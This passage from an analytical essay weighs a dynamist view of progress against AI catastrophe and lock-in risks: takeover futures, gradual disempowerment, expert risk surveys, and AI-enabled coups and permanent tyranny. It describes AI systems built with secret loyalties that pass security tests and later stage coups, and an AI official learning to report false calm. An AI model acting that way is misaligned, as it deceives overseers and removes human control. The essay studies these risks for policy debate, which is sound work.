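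This foresight drew on decades of trial and error, because the theory behind the calculation came from earlier, harmless experiments. Such foresight can still fail. In 1954 American weapons scientists expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test to yield about 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had overlooked a reaction in one form of lithium. The earlier calculation also got little open criticism, because a small group did it in wartime secrecy. Almost none of the people who would have died if it was wrong had any chance to check it.

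Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is zero, and further research might provide the answer. Atmospheric ignition was also a speculative risk, and physicists did their research before the first nuclear test. AI researchers have no comparable theory for calculating what a superintelligent system would do, so much of their evidence has to come from experiments on weaker systems. A rule that stopped all of those experiments would make it harder to judge whether a stronger system was safe to build.

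## Whether extinction or AI takeover would end all experiment

The argument for reducing AI risk relies on extinction being an absorbing state, one that can't be left. For people it plainly is, but other beings might still try new things. Another species might evolve, aliens might arrive, or the machines that killed everyone might go on inventing. So whether extinction closes the future depends on whose future a dynamist has in mind. A takeover that leaves people alive but powerless raises the same difficulty, because plenty of experiments might go on around them.

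The table compares four possible futures by whether anyone tries new things, whether anyone corrects mistakes, and whether people take part. The first two tests come from Postrel's definition of dynamism, and the third comes from Toner.

| Future | Does anyone try new things? | Does anyone correct mistakes? | Do people take part? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An empty Earth | Not unless newcomers appear | Not unless newcomers appear | No |
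| One AI with a fixed goal | Yes, where it helps the goal | Yes, except a mistake in the goal | No |
| Many competing AIs and no humans | Yes | Yes, by the AIs' standards | No |
| Comfortable humans with no say | Yes, but mostly AIs | Yes, but humans can't insist on it | Only in private life |

### An empty Earth might not stay empty

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill estimates that if humans died out but most other mammals survived, the chance that another species would rebuild civilisation is more than 50%. Earth should stay habitable for hundreds of millions of years, and in that time another species could develop high intelligence and a culture that builds on itself. If none did, or if all life on Earth died, he puts the chance that aliens would eventually settle our part of the universe at around 50%.

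If both figures are 50%, human extinction has a 25% chance of leaving our region empty for good. In the other 75% of cases, others live here instead. MacAskill therefore gives 75% as an example of how much less preventing extinction might be worth to someone who expects the newcomers to do as well as humans would have. Both figures are his own judgement, and there is little evidence to check them against. Earth has had complex animals for more than half a billion years and, as far as we know, only one species has built a civilisation.

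This makes extinction less final, but only over very long periods. Another mammal would presumably need millions of years to evolve the necessary brain, so the possibility matters to someone who counts every future year but not to someone who counts only the next ten thousand. In the "time of perils" example, cutting this century's risk by a tenth was worth about sixteen centuries. If there is a 75% chance that newcomers would make as much of the future as people would have, that cut is worth only about four centuries. On the same assumptions, it would still justify giving up a century of experiments.

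AI is also unlikely to leave Earth without a civilisation. MacAskill expects that an AI that disempowered or killed humanity would probably build a growing civilisation itself, leaving no room for one built by the descendants of raccoons. According to Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, experts generally worry that people will either turn powerful AI into a weapon or lose control of it. Its use as a weapon seems more likely to leave Earth without a civilisation, because an engineered disease could kill every human, spare most other mammals, and leave no machines able to keep themselves running.

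### One AI with one goal

An AI that spread through space in pursuit of a fixed goal would leave less room for future experiment than human extinction alone, because it would occupy the places that another species or aliens might have taken.

An AI that took over would still try many new things. The machine in Bostrom's example, which turns the solar system into a calculating device, would have to invent ways of taking planets apart. Some attempts would fail, and it would learn from them. But it would have no reason to reconsider whether the calculation was worth using up the solar system. If its goal stayed fixed, nobody could ever correct the mistake people made in choosing that goal.

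Postrel would recognise this future as an extreme technocracy, in which change is endless but centrally directed towards a fixed goal. The machine might even run out of things to try once it had found the best method of calculating. A dynamist can therefore consider this future closed without deciding whether machines have moral worth.

### Many AIs and nobody else

Suppose instead that humans are gone and millions of AI systems with different goals trade, argue and improve on one another's inventions, with no one directing them. Except for the absence of humans, this looks much like the society Postrel admires.

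Toner adds a requirement of human agency, which rules it out. She acknowledges that Postrel doesn't write about agency directly, but thinks the book makes clear that Postrel wouldn't celebrate a world in which rich corporations created and competed while most people had no way to join in. Toner thinks that without this requirement, the ideal becomes that of the effective accelerationists, or e/acc, an online movement that welcomes technological growth more or less wherever it leads. She considers that ideal "much easier to achieve, much less appealing", and borrows Bostrom's phrase for it, "a Disneyland with no children".

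In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom used the image of a Disneyland without children for a society full of technical marvels in which nobody is conscious. That is a different defect from a lack of human agency. If the AIs were conscious and enjoyed their lives, there would be someone to benefit from the marvels, even if they weren't human. Toner sets aside the agency of posthuman beings as a can of worms, which is reasonable in a short essay. But a dynamist has to consider whether such beings have agency in order to know whether a takeover would end all experiment.

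Some people have long welcomed such successors. The roboticist Hans Moravec called intelligent machines humanity's "mind children" in a 1988 book of that name, and thought of them as heirs who would carry its culture further than people could. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning (training by reward), gave a talk in 2023 called "AI Succession", in which he argued that people should prepare for AI to succeed them instead of resisting it. Sutton also opposes centralised control of AI, so a person can share the dynamists' distrust of planners and be quite content for the planners' subjects to be machines. Deutsch's theory of knowledge gives this position some support, since he counts anything that can create explanations as a person. On that definition, a world of sufficiently creative AIs would have people taking part in it. (It doesn't follow that they may kill the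 people already here, and Deutsch doesn't suggest it.)

In his Forethought essay, MacAskill points out that to think AI takeover bad for the long-term future, a person must judge that the AIs' civilisation would be worse than a human-controlled one. Believing that some civilisation is better than none isn't enough, because the AIs would probably have one. MacAskill suspects that most readers do think the AIs' would be worse, but he compares this to judging whether the world would go better under American or Chinese dominance. Dynamists are reluctant to make such judgements, since they don't claim to know how strangers will use their freedom.

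They can still object to takeover without preferring humans as such, because a forced succession is a single experiment that everybody undergoes at once. Those who think it a mistake can't keep a community going elsewhere to show that they were right. Moravec's machine heirs resemble children, and parents don't usually think the future has closed because their children will outlive them, but children don't usually kill their parents to inherit. If machines gradually joined human society and anyone could decline to live among them, Postrel's rival sets of rules would survive.

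The AIs might also correct fewer kinds of mistake than people do. A company run for human customers may drop a product because it hurts or bores them. Competition among AIs for resources is only sure to remove errors that make a competitor lose. It might reward curiosity or only growth, and it might end with one winner whose goal is fixed. Nobody knows which of these would happen, or whether any of the AIs would be conscious, so allowing a takeover would be reckless even if some possible successors would deserve the future.

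### Comfortable people with no say

People might also survive an AI takeover and live well. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) use the term "relative disempowerment" for one version of this, in which people keep a good deal of wealth, perhaps through capital they own or a basic income, while their share of influence over the economy falls towards zero. They compare the position of human culture in such a world to that of many Indigenous cultures in North America today. Modern tools have helped Indigenous artists make more elaborate work and share it more widely, but their cultures remain marginal in the states around them.

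Many small experiments would survive an AI takeover that left people comfortable. A person could try an odd diet, found a choir or live in a commune. But nobody could change what the machines built next door, or which laws applied to the commune. The children who smashed the cars on Disneyland's Autopia ride never voted on a new design, yet they got one because Disneyland needed them to keep coming. People in an AI economy would lack that influence because the economy would no longer need them.

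Dynamists might disagree about whether this future is closed. Someone who mainly values invention could be satisfied with it, and someone who values private freedom could be fairly satisfied. Toner could not, and neither could Kulveit and colleagues, who regard it as an enormous loss of human potential even if nobody's quality of life falls. Life might not stay comfortable either. In what Kulveit and colleagues call absolute disempowerment, AIs outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks rich. They think this could end in extinction.

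### A loss with no single moment

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control to AI gradually, even if no AI ever plotted against anyone and each one did roughly what its owner asked. Most other accounts of AI takeover involve a sudden act, such as a coup by a machine that had hidden its intentions. Economies, cultures and states serve people reasonably well today because people steer them on purpose, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and because they all need human work and thought to function. Kulveit and colleagues think we underrate the need for human work because we have never seen a society without it.

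In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and about 60% of GDP has gone to pay for labour for over a century. People earn money by producing things, and their spending influences what gets produced. If AI does the work, wages shrink as a share of the economy, and so does the spending that depends on them, unless there is a great deal of redistribution. This weakens Hayek's case for prices, because prices reflect what buyers want in proportion to what they can pay. A rise in the price of tin might mostly reflect demand from machines, and people would economise on tin to meet that demand.

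States depend on people too. Governments need taxpayers, and they need soldiers and officials, who can refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and tend to answer less to their citizens because they can do without their taxes. A state that taxed AI companies and used machines for its police and army would need its citizens even less. (A human ruler could exploit this, but on their account the drift needs no such person.)

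Competition drives each of these changes. A firm that insists on human oversight becomes slower than its rivals, and a country that does so fears falling behind others. Trying to fix one problem can also make another worse. For example, if a government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, people won't starve, but they will rely for that income on a state that doesn't need them.

This is a problem for anyone who relies on trial and error, which usually depends on people noticing when something breaks. Each step may succeed by the standards of whoever takes it, leaving no accident to investigate, and the means of objecting weaken in the meantime. Kulveit and colleagues suggest watching for the drift itself, for example by measuring AI's share of GDP separately from labour and capital, or the fraction of major company decisions made mainly by AI systems. Collecting these figures would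 fit Toner's preference for transparency and wouldn't require anyone to stop an experiment.

Kulveit and colleagues consider the loss "effectively irreversible" once it has gone far enough. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, doubts that society would get that far without resistance. He thinks their account puts too much weight on technology as the cause and includes only the feedback that makes matters worse. People interpret what is happening to them and organise against it, so a forecast of disempowerment could provoke the resistance that prevents it. He cites a historian's comparison of technology to an open door, which people still have to decide to walk through. Jedlička doesn't expect the resistance to be peaceful. His "social singularity" is a sudden break in social life that people bring about because they expect a transformative AI, whether or not it arrives.

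His objection is strongest for the early stages, when workers can still strike and voters' taxes still matter. People then have ways of stopping the drift and would probably use them at some point. The objection is weaker for the late stages. Past resistance worked partly because employers and governments depended on people, and Kulveit and colleagues expect that dependence to disappear. A strike gives workers little leverage if nobody needs their work. The path may therefore be easy to leave at first and nearly impossible to leave later, and if no obvious event marks the change, people could miss the last good chance without knowing it.

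### How likely researchers think these outcomes are

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, is one of the largest surveys on the subject. In October 2023 they collected predictions from 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. One question was how likely future advances in AI were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports that 1,321 researchers answered it. Their answers varied widely, with a median of 5%, a mean of 16.2%, and the middle 90% running from 0% to 70%.

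The question sets no deadline, but if we spread the risk evenly over the rest of this century, the median answer comes to about 0.07% a year, not far from the 0.1% in the toy model. For somebody who counts only the next 100 years, halving that risk would justify losing about 1.7% of experiments. The figure rises to nearly 6% with the mean answer and about 28% with an answer of 70%. Researchers who agreed on everything else could therefore still differ by a factor of sixteen about how much regulation is worthwhile.

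The wording also combines extinction with disempowerment, so the answers don't show how likely respondents thought each one was. Some respondents may not have considered a permanent loss of influence severe if people still lived comfortably. Someone who agrees with Sutton might give a high probability without believing that the outcome would close off the future.

These answers are three years old, which is a long time in AI. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, published in 2025, mentions a 2024 round of the survey whose results were not yet out. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reports a newer survey of AI researchers, in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. That suggests worry, but it can't replace a probability estimate.

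Between May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asked a panel of AI experts how likely AI is to directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. If AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, the median forecast is 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030, the median forecasts rise to 5% and 10%. These numbers probably overstate the risk of extinction, because most such catastrophes would leave billions of people alive. They also exclude comfortable disempowerment, which could happen without anyone dying.

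Individual estimates vary even more. Scribner reports that the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of doom at 99.99% and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, puts it at 10% to 25%, while the AI pioneer Yann LeCun thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* (McGreevy, 2026) reports a figure for literal extinction within a decade, but other estimates include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of control over society. Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer, gives 10% to 20% and says that anyone who offers such a number is "just making a wild guess".

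AI systems' estimates vary much less than people's. Kauk put the survey question to 241 language models and got a median of 10%, with the middle 90% of models between 3.5% and 15.8%. Loss of control over AI was the most likely cause in 88% of the models' answers. Kauk thinks the models are probably repeating an average of what people have written, in which case the similarity of their answers adds little to the human evidence.

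Some experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. If people lose control gradually, there may be no smaller disaster to prompt those rules.

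## Whether AI could make a totalitarian regime permanent

People could also lose control of the future to a ruler or small group that uses AI to take total power and never loses it. A permanent tyranny would give dynamists much more reason to accept regulation than one that falls after about a century. It therefore matters how low a regime's yearly risk of falling could get. To have an even chance of lasting a thousand years, a regime would have to keep that risk at about 0.07%. Nazi Germany lasted twelve years, and the Soviet Union about seventy.

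### Why totalitarian regimes have ended

"The Totalitarian Threat", economist Bryan Caplan's chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), examines the record of totalitarian regimes. Caplan defines a totalitarian regime as one that tries to remake human nature and therefore needs an all-embracing ideology, a single party, police terror, and control of the economy, the armed forces and the news. Ordinary authoritarian regimes have less ambitious goals and have been much more durable.

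Nazi Germany fell only because it lost a war. Hitler faced no serious opposition at home, and Caplan thinks he could have ruled for life if he had followed the less aggressive foreign policy his generals wanted. Stalin and Mao did rule for life, but their regimes softened under their successors. Nikita Khrushchev kept the structure of Stalin's state, but he killed far fewer people and released most of the slave labourers. The colleagues who removed him stopped public discussion of the party's mistakes but did not bring back mass murder. As these leaders aged, the party ran short of reliable veterans of Stalin's time, and in 1985 it appointed the 54-year-old Mikhail Gorbachev. He began moderate reforms but lost control of them, and the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991. In China, Deng Xiaoping began moving towards a market economy soon after Mao's death.

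Caplan argues that these systems collapsed because their new leaders had lost faith in totalitarianism and were no longer willing to accept the sacrifices it required. They had lost faith largely because people in freer countries were plainly richer and happier, which senior officials were the most likely to see for themselves. He rejects the explanation that the systems collapsed because they didn't work, since Communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people, and conditions were comparatively good when the reforms began.

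A regime can cut off contact with the outside world, as North Korea and Communist Albania did. But it then has no one to borrow ideas from, and may fall so far behind that foreign countries can remove it at little risk. So a totalitarian state must either expose its future leaders to a better example or grow weak. A world totalitarian state would escape this dilemma, because it could stagnate without falling behind anyone. Stagnation might even help it, since officials can apply a ban on all change, the purest form of what Postrel calls stasis, more easily than a ban on only the changes that threaten the regime.

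Caplan admits there are few cases to learn from and counts the collapse of the whole Soviet bloc as roughly one. He is probably too confident that the Politburo could have saved the Soviet Union by considering only hard-liners for the top job. He concedes that perhaps nobody could have foreseen Khrushchev's turn against Stalin. If a party can't tell which loyal officials will change their minds once in charge, trying harder to pick a safe successor may not be enough.

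### What ending old age would add

Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, lists four overlapping reasons why past governments have been unstable. The table gives an example of each reason and a way AI might remove it.

| Source of instability | Past example | How AI might remove it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Foreign intervention | The Spanish conquest of the Aztec empire | One power dominates the world |
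| Ageing and death | The successors of Stalin and Mao | Rulers live on, or AI systems rule for them |
| New technology | The printing press, which helped Protestantism spread | One power stays far ahead, or nothing major is left to invent |
| Rebellion | Military coups | AI soldiers and police obey only the ruler |

They aren't sure how much ageing matters. They cite Caplan, who thinks succession was the main reason the Communist regimes changed, but also an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg, which found that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged.

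The two findings are compatible. Sandberg's average covers dictators in general, many of whom lose power long before they would die of old age, whereas Stalin and Mao had already dealt with their rivals. Suppose a ruler takes power thirty years before he would die of old age, and has a 5% chance each year of losing it for some other reason. He can expect to rule for about 15.5 years, and ending ageing would raise that only to 20. If his yearly chance of losing power for other reasons is 0.1%, ending ageing would raise his expected rule from just under 30 years to 1,000.

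So the four-year figure is good evidence that longer lives alone wouldn't make today's dictatorships permanent, but poor evidence about a regime that has also removed its other dangers. The same reasoning applies to the rest of the table. A regime that can't suffer a coup may still lose a war, and one that rules the whole world may still get a reforming leader like Gorbachev. To become anything like permanent, a regime has to deal with all four dangers.

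### How AI could remove each cause

A rebellion can succeed if people the regime relies on join it or stand aside, or if there are enough rebels to defeat the forces that stay loyal. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AI could prevent rebellions from succeeding in either way. If loyal AI systems replaced the people in the army, police and civil service, the regime would have no human supporters left to change sides, and with enough of these systems it could outnumber any rebels.

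AI systems don't age. In his Forethought essay, MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s, or training an AGI that closely imitated him. Stalin could then have lived indefinitely and filled every post in the Politburo, the police and the army with a copy of himself. Khrushchev could not have succeeded him, and none of his officials would have been secretly liberal. MacAskill thinks such a regime could last indefinitely if outsiders left it alone.

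The copies might not cooperate, though. Stalin was intensely suspicious of the people around him, so thousands of copies of him would presumably distrust one another, and they might disagree about which of them should rule. A sensible tyrant would instead fill the lower posts with obedient machines that didn't seek power. That would still solve the problem of succession, as long as the machines stayed loyal over the centuries.

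Loyal officials alone would not protect a regime from foreign intervention. It would also have to dominate the world or at least be safe from attack. MacAskill considers it reasonably likely that a single dominant power will emerge in the decades after AGI. Caplan was doubtful when Bostrom suggested that a country might use a breakthrough in AI to subjugate the others. He thought modern communications made it highly implausible that the first country could keep the breakthrough to itself for long enough. That was a reasonable view in 2008, but it assumes that a short lead would not be enough. If AGI brings explosive technological development, as MacAskill expects, a lead of a few months might be decisive.

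New technology would also be less of a threat to a dominant regime. An invention can bring a new group to power when competing groups are fairly evenly matched, but it is much less likely to help a powerless faction overtake a government that controls almost everything.

A regime could be permanent without ruling the world if defence became much easier than attack. The example of freer neighbours might no longer matter. Soviet officials lost faith in their system when they saw how well people lived elsewhere, but the loyalty of an AI official built to serve the regime would not depend on such faith. This would be terrible for the people inside, but other countries could keep experimenting, so the future as a whole would remain open.

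The population might also come to approve of its rulers. MacAskill expects that most beings created after AGI will be AIs whose designers chose their preferences, and that parents or governments will probably be able to choose human children's preferences too. He thinks a dictator with these powers is more likely to rule over people designed to endorse him than over people who secretly hate him. Such a ruler wouldn't need surveillance, since nobody would rebel. Caplan described a cruder version, in which a regime breeds loyal citizens in test tubes and raises them in state orphanages.

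A regime could remove the danger of rebellion more thoroughly by designing its population than by policing it, but with human beings this would take decades. The regime would have to control its existing citizens, who would have good reason to object, until the new ones grew up.

### AI-enabled coups

Somebody has to gain this kind of power before they can make it permanent. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that a very small group, or even one person, could gain it in an established democracy. They consider AI that is better than the top human experts at skills such as strategy, weapons development and hacking. If AI replaced soldiers, a head of state could insist that it put his commands above the law.

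The leaders of an AI company could instead build systems that are secretly loyal to them. Military robots built this way might pass every security test, enter service and later carry out a coup. A chief executive whose staff were mostly loyal AIs could have them build the same hidden loyalty into the next generation without any other human knowing. A few officials or executives might also keep the most capable systems for themselves and use them to gain power until they could stage a coup.

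Once in power, the new rulers could use AI to replace even the people who had helped them. Anyone who foresees this has a reason to refuse to join a coup, but this protects a country only while the plotters still need human accomplices.

Davidson and colleagues recommend that companies audit their systems for secret loyalties and share the most capable ones with several groups. They also want governments to buy AI for critical purposes from more than one independent supplier. Dynamists should find most of these measures easy to accept, because they preserve independent decision-makers and prevent few experiments. But the case for them rests on an analysis of what more capable AI would make possible. Nobody has yet used AI to carry out such a coup, so there is no record from which to estimate how often one would succeed.

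### The calibration dilemma

The record of how today's regimes use AI is mixed. Feldstein and Joshi (2026), in *The Disruptive Politics of AI*, conclude that AI has become a crucial tool of repression because of its scale, speed and efficiency, but also helps activists organise and hold governments to account. In a discussion hosted by Truex, *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships*, Molly Roberts recalled that people once expected social media to be good only for democracy, but it has helped organisers at some times and repressors at others. She expects much the same of AI.

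In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) go further and argue that a perfect police state is "mathematically out of reach". Any system that predicts who is dangerous needs a threshold for raising an alarm. A regime that sets it low catches more opponents but also punishes more innocent people, who learn that obedience won't keep them safe. A regime that sets it high angers fewer people but misses more real threats. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the autocrat's calibration dilemma, and think it makes regimes swing between harsh control and sudden retreat.

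Their main example is China's Health Code, which gave people a green, yellow or red status during the covid pandemic and could stop them from travelling or leaving home. It forced some people to quarantine without a clear explanation or a workable way to appeal. In 2022, officials in Henan province reportedly turned bank depositors' codes red to stop them travelling to a protest about their frozen savings. That November, protests against lockdowns broke out across the country. Some people held up blank sheets of paper to express dissent without using forbidden words. On December 7 the government announced its most sweeping easing of restrictions since the pandemic began, while the authorities detained or pressured some protesters.

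After the protests that began in 2022, Iran's government installed AI-driven cameras to detect women who broke the rules on covering their hair, but women kept defying the rules. The cameras also did not prevent the uprising of January 2026, when millions of people protested in all 31 provinces. The regime survived by using live ammunition and foreign militias, and may have killed more than 30,000 people.

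These cases count less against the idea of a permanent tyranny than they might seem to. Both regimes survived. China's Health Code was designed to control a disease, and much of the anger was about the lockdowns themselves, so it is a poor test of a system for finding dissidents. Officials in Henan misused the system deliberately, rather than because it made a wrong prediction. Iran's cameras may have identified women accurately enough, but the women defied the rules anyway. The cases show that surveillance can't replace force, but not that inaccurate surveillance brings regimes down.

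### Would better AI escape the dilemma?

Anastasopoulos and Lian say that more accurate AI would not solve the problem, because real opponents are so rare. In their example, a system that is 99% accurate scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats. It flags about ten real threats and 10,000 innocent people. Only about one in a thousand people it flags is dangerous, so the police must either ignore most alarms or spend their time harassing harmless citizens.

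They write that "no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic", which is true of the multiplication but not of the accuracy. Here is the result if the system still catches 99% of real threats but raises fewer false alarms:

| Innocent people flagged by mistake | Real threats flagged | Innocents flagged | Share of flagged people who are real threats |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 10 | 10,000 | 0.1% |
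| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 100 | 9% |
| 1 in a million | 10 | 1 | 91% |

In a country of 1.4 billion people with the same share of opponents, the 99% accurate system would flag about 14 million innocent people, and the best one about 1,400. A ruthless government could easily tolerate 1,400. Caplan observes that after Stalin, the Soviet Union kept its people in fear by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year.

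No single test has to be that accurate. If a regime examined everyone flagged by the first system with another 99% accurate test, about 100 innocent people would still be flagged, and after one more such test, about one. Nearly all of the real threats would still be flagged too. Human analysts can't examine 10,000 people quickly, which is why Anastasopoulos and Lian regard human checks as a bottleneck, but AI analysts might be able to. Repeated testing works only if the tests make different mistakes. If they all flag people who leave their phones at home, a forgetful person will be flagged every time.

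Anastasopoulos and Lian make two better arguments than the one from rarity. The first is that people adapt. They use coded language, change their routes and meet in private, so a system trained on last month's behaviour may miss this month's. This is a serious problem for software that looks for particular words or movements, but it would be a smaller one for an AI that understands conversation as well as a human informer does. A code is useful only if the other conspirators can learn it, so an AI that could pass for one of them might learn it too.

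But no system can find evidence that doesn't exist. Many people in a dictatorship pretend to be loyal, and some don't know that they would join a protest until they see their neighbours doing it. A regime might become very good at finding people who have begun to organise and still be surprised when a million apparently loyal citizens protest on the same day. Brain scans, which Caplan thought might one day expose secret sceptics in the party, could reveal what people think now but perhaps not what they would do if the regime looked weak.

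The other argument is that a dictatorship corrupts its own data. Local officials hide unrest when their superiors want calm, and exaggerate threats when their superiors want vigilance. Companies that sell surveillance systems overstate how well they work. Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023) quotes the abstract of a study that found a related problem in Chinese censorship. Censorship AI became less accurate where there had already been more censorship and repression, because fear makes people hide their opinions and the AI learns less from what they write. Accuracy fell most in a crisis, when people reveal what they really think, and more data didn't easily fix the problem.

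This evidence from real systems suggests that they are least reliable when rulers need them most. It is less clear whether this pattern would apply to AGI. An AI official with no career to protect has less reason than a human official to lie about unrest in its district, although one rewarded for keeping the district calm might learn to report calm even when there is unrest. A ruler with AI agents everywhere could also collect information directly instead of relying on what people post or officials report.

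Adaptation and bad data make it doubtful that a regime could reach one false alarm per million people without also missing many real opponents. A regime might still manage it, but it may not need such accuracy. Prediction is valuable mainly to rulers who fear what will happen once a crowd has gathered. If the soldiers facing the crowd will obey any order, the regime can survive a protest it didn't predict.

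### Enforcers who shirk

Human soldiers don't obey every order. Lian (2026), in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem*, points out that a ruler who can see everything still needs people to act on that information, who can shirk, defect or disobey. AI may make it harder for them to do so. Nagawa (2026), in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, argues that civil servants have been able to resist abuses of power partly because politicians couldn't observe them well. Governments can now combine records from many separate systems to find officials they consider disloyal.

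Officials can also resist the monitoring. *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (Gunitsky, 2026) describes a Chinese system called Zero Trust, which compared records from more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. The system apparently worked, but the rulers still needed the officials it had caught, and local governments began to roll it back in 2019 under pressure from the bureaucrats it was monitoring.

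A ruler who replaced those people with AI wouldn't have this problem. Gunitsky quotes Margarita Simonyan, the head of the Russian broadcaster RT, who was pleased that some of its presenters don't exist, because they need no salary and the police won't search their homes. They also won't walk into a live broadcast with an anti-war sign, as a Russian television employee did in 2022. The prime minister of the United Arab Emirates announced in 2026 that AI agents would take over half of federal government operations within two years.

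But somebody has to build, maintain and retrain these systems. Gunitsky and Bruce Schneier, his co-author on the article that the post summarises, call these engineers "digital praetorians", after the guards who protected Roman emperors and sometimes replaced them. A dictator can't judge their work, so during a coup they could delay an alert by a few hours or make a recognition system fail without the regime knowing why. Russia seems to understand how much it needs such people. After many IT workers fled in 2022, it offered those who stayed subsidised mortgages and exempted them from mobilisation.

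Most autocracies also can't build the most capable AI themselves, so they will have to rent it from abroad. In June 2026 a US export order barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two most advanced models, and the company shut them off for everyone until the end of the month. A ruler whose police force ran on rented models could suddenly lose that force.

For now, automated enforcers don't overcome Lian's objection, because a ruler who uses them still depends on people. He needs fewer of them, but each can do more damage. Gunitsky expects this to remain true for the foreseeable future, although he mentions a prominent AI researcher who was convinced that AI systems would soon run themselves.

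AGI could change the answer because, by definition, it can do the work of both engineers and soldiers. The ruler would no longer need people to enforce his rule, but he would still need to know that his machines were loyal. He couldn't check this himself, just as he couldn't check the engineers' work, and the last humans to train the system might have secretly made it loyal to themselves. Enforcing his rule would therefore depend on solving the alignment problem. If he failed, his subjects still might not go free, because machines that obey no human might keep power for themselves.

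A ruler is most vulnerable while replacing human enforcers with AI, because he still depends on engineers who can see that they will soon be dispensable. Which orders AI systems will follow matters most at that stage. *Law-Following AI* warns that government agents not designed to obey the law may be much more willing than human employees to carry out unlawful orders. Agents that refused such orders would preserve some of the protection that reluctant officials now provide. These agents would help less after a successful coup, when the ruler could change the law or replace them.

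### Caplan's estimates

Caplan put the chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within the next thousand years, and then last for a thousand years or more, at 5%. He called this guesswork and also gave some conditional estimates. If the number of independent countries doesn't fall, he puts the chance at 0.1%, and if it falls to one, at 25%. Together with the overall figure, this implies that he gave the world no more than a 20% chance of becoming a single country. (It is also why he worried about people who propose world government as a protection against other catastrophes.)

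He also estimates the chance of lasting world totalitarianism if genetic screening for personality becomes cheap and accurate. He puts it at 3% if parents are free to use the screening as they choose, and at 10% if governments regulate it extensively. He thinks parents would want many different things for their children, while governments would be tempted to screen for conformity. He therefore wants individuals to be free to use such technologies and governments' use of them to be heavily scrutinized. A dynamist could apply the same distinction to AI by limiting what police forces and armies may do with it before limiting what everyone else may build.

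A 5% risk spread evenly over a thousand years is about 0.005% a year, a twentieth of the annual risk in the toy model. For someone who counts only the next 100 years, halving that risk would justify losing about 0.13% of experiments. If AI caused the whole 5% to fall within this century, halving it would justify losing about 1.3%.

Caplan made these estimates in 2008, thinking mainly of brain scans, genetic engineering and longer lives, so they don't reflect what people have since learned about AI. They also cover only a world government, and exclude a regime that lasts for ever within its own borders. AI officials indifferent to life in other countries could make such a regime more likely.

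## Whether values can be locked in for millions of years

Caplan's estimates concern tyrannies that last a thousand years or more. In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman claim that AGI would let people build institutions that pursue almost any chosen values for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions. Those values could be a tyrant's, but they could also belong to a religion, a group of friends or a well-meaning elected assembly. The three argue mainly that such institutions are feasible, and say little about how likely anyone is to build one.

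### Two definitions of lock-in

In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) describes losing our potential as "getting locked into a bad set of futures", such as extinction or a dystopia from which nobody can recover. By his definition, lock-in happens when key aspects of a civilisation's future become "almost impossible to change". Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman instead define it by how few outcomes still seem likely to an observer who has watched millions of civilisations like ours, rather than to someone who hasn't thought about it.

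The definitions differ on rulers who could change course but almost certainly never will. Imagine that seven people who don't age rule the world and could call a free election tomorrow without anyone stopping them. But all seven enjoy ruling, they picked one another for that reason, and the well-informed observer gives them a one-in-a-million chance of ever calling one. Their rule is locked in by the second definition. It is also locked in by Ord's if we ask what everyone else can do, but not if we ask what the seven can do. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman avoid Ord's definition because it requires deciding whose options count, which is especially hard when designers have made some of the beings concerned dislike change. MacAskill also treats such rulers as a central case in his Forethought essay.

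Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman admit that the second definition doesn't distinguish a group that hastily fixes its first guess about the ideal society from one that has thought for centuries and probably won't change its mind, but would still listen to an argument. A dynamist would object to the first group but might not object to the second. So predictability alone doesn't close the future in the dynamist's sense. It also matters whether people who notice a mistake can still correct it.

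### Storing values exactly

Anyone who wanted to fix some values for a million years would first have to keep a record of them without errors. Computers can do this by storing several copies and taking a majority vote. Suppose each copy of a rule has a 1% chance of becoming corrupted in a year, independently of the others. With three copies, the vote goes wrong only if at least two are corrupt. If p is the chance that any one copy is corrupt, the probability of this is

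3p²(1 − p) + p³

which is about 0.03% when p is 1%. With five copies, at least three have to be corrupt, which happens about 0.001% of the time. Each extra pair of copies cuts the chance of error by a factor of roughly thirty.

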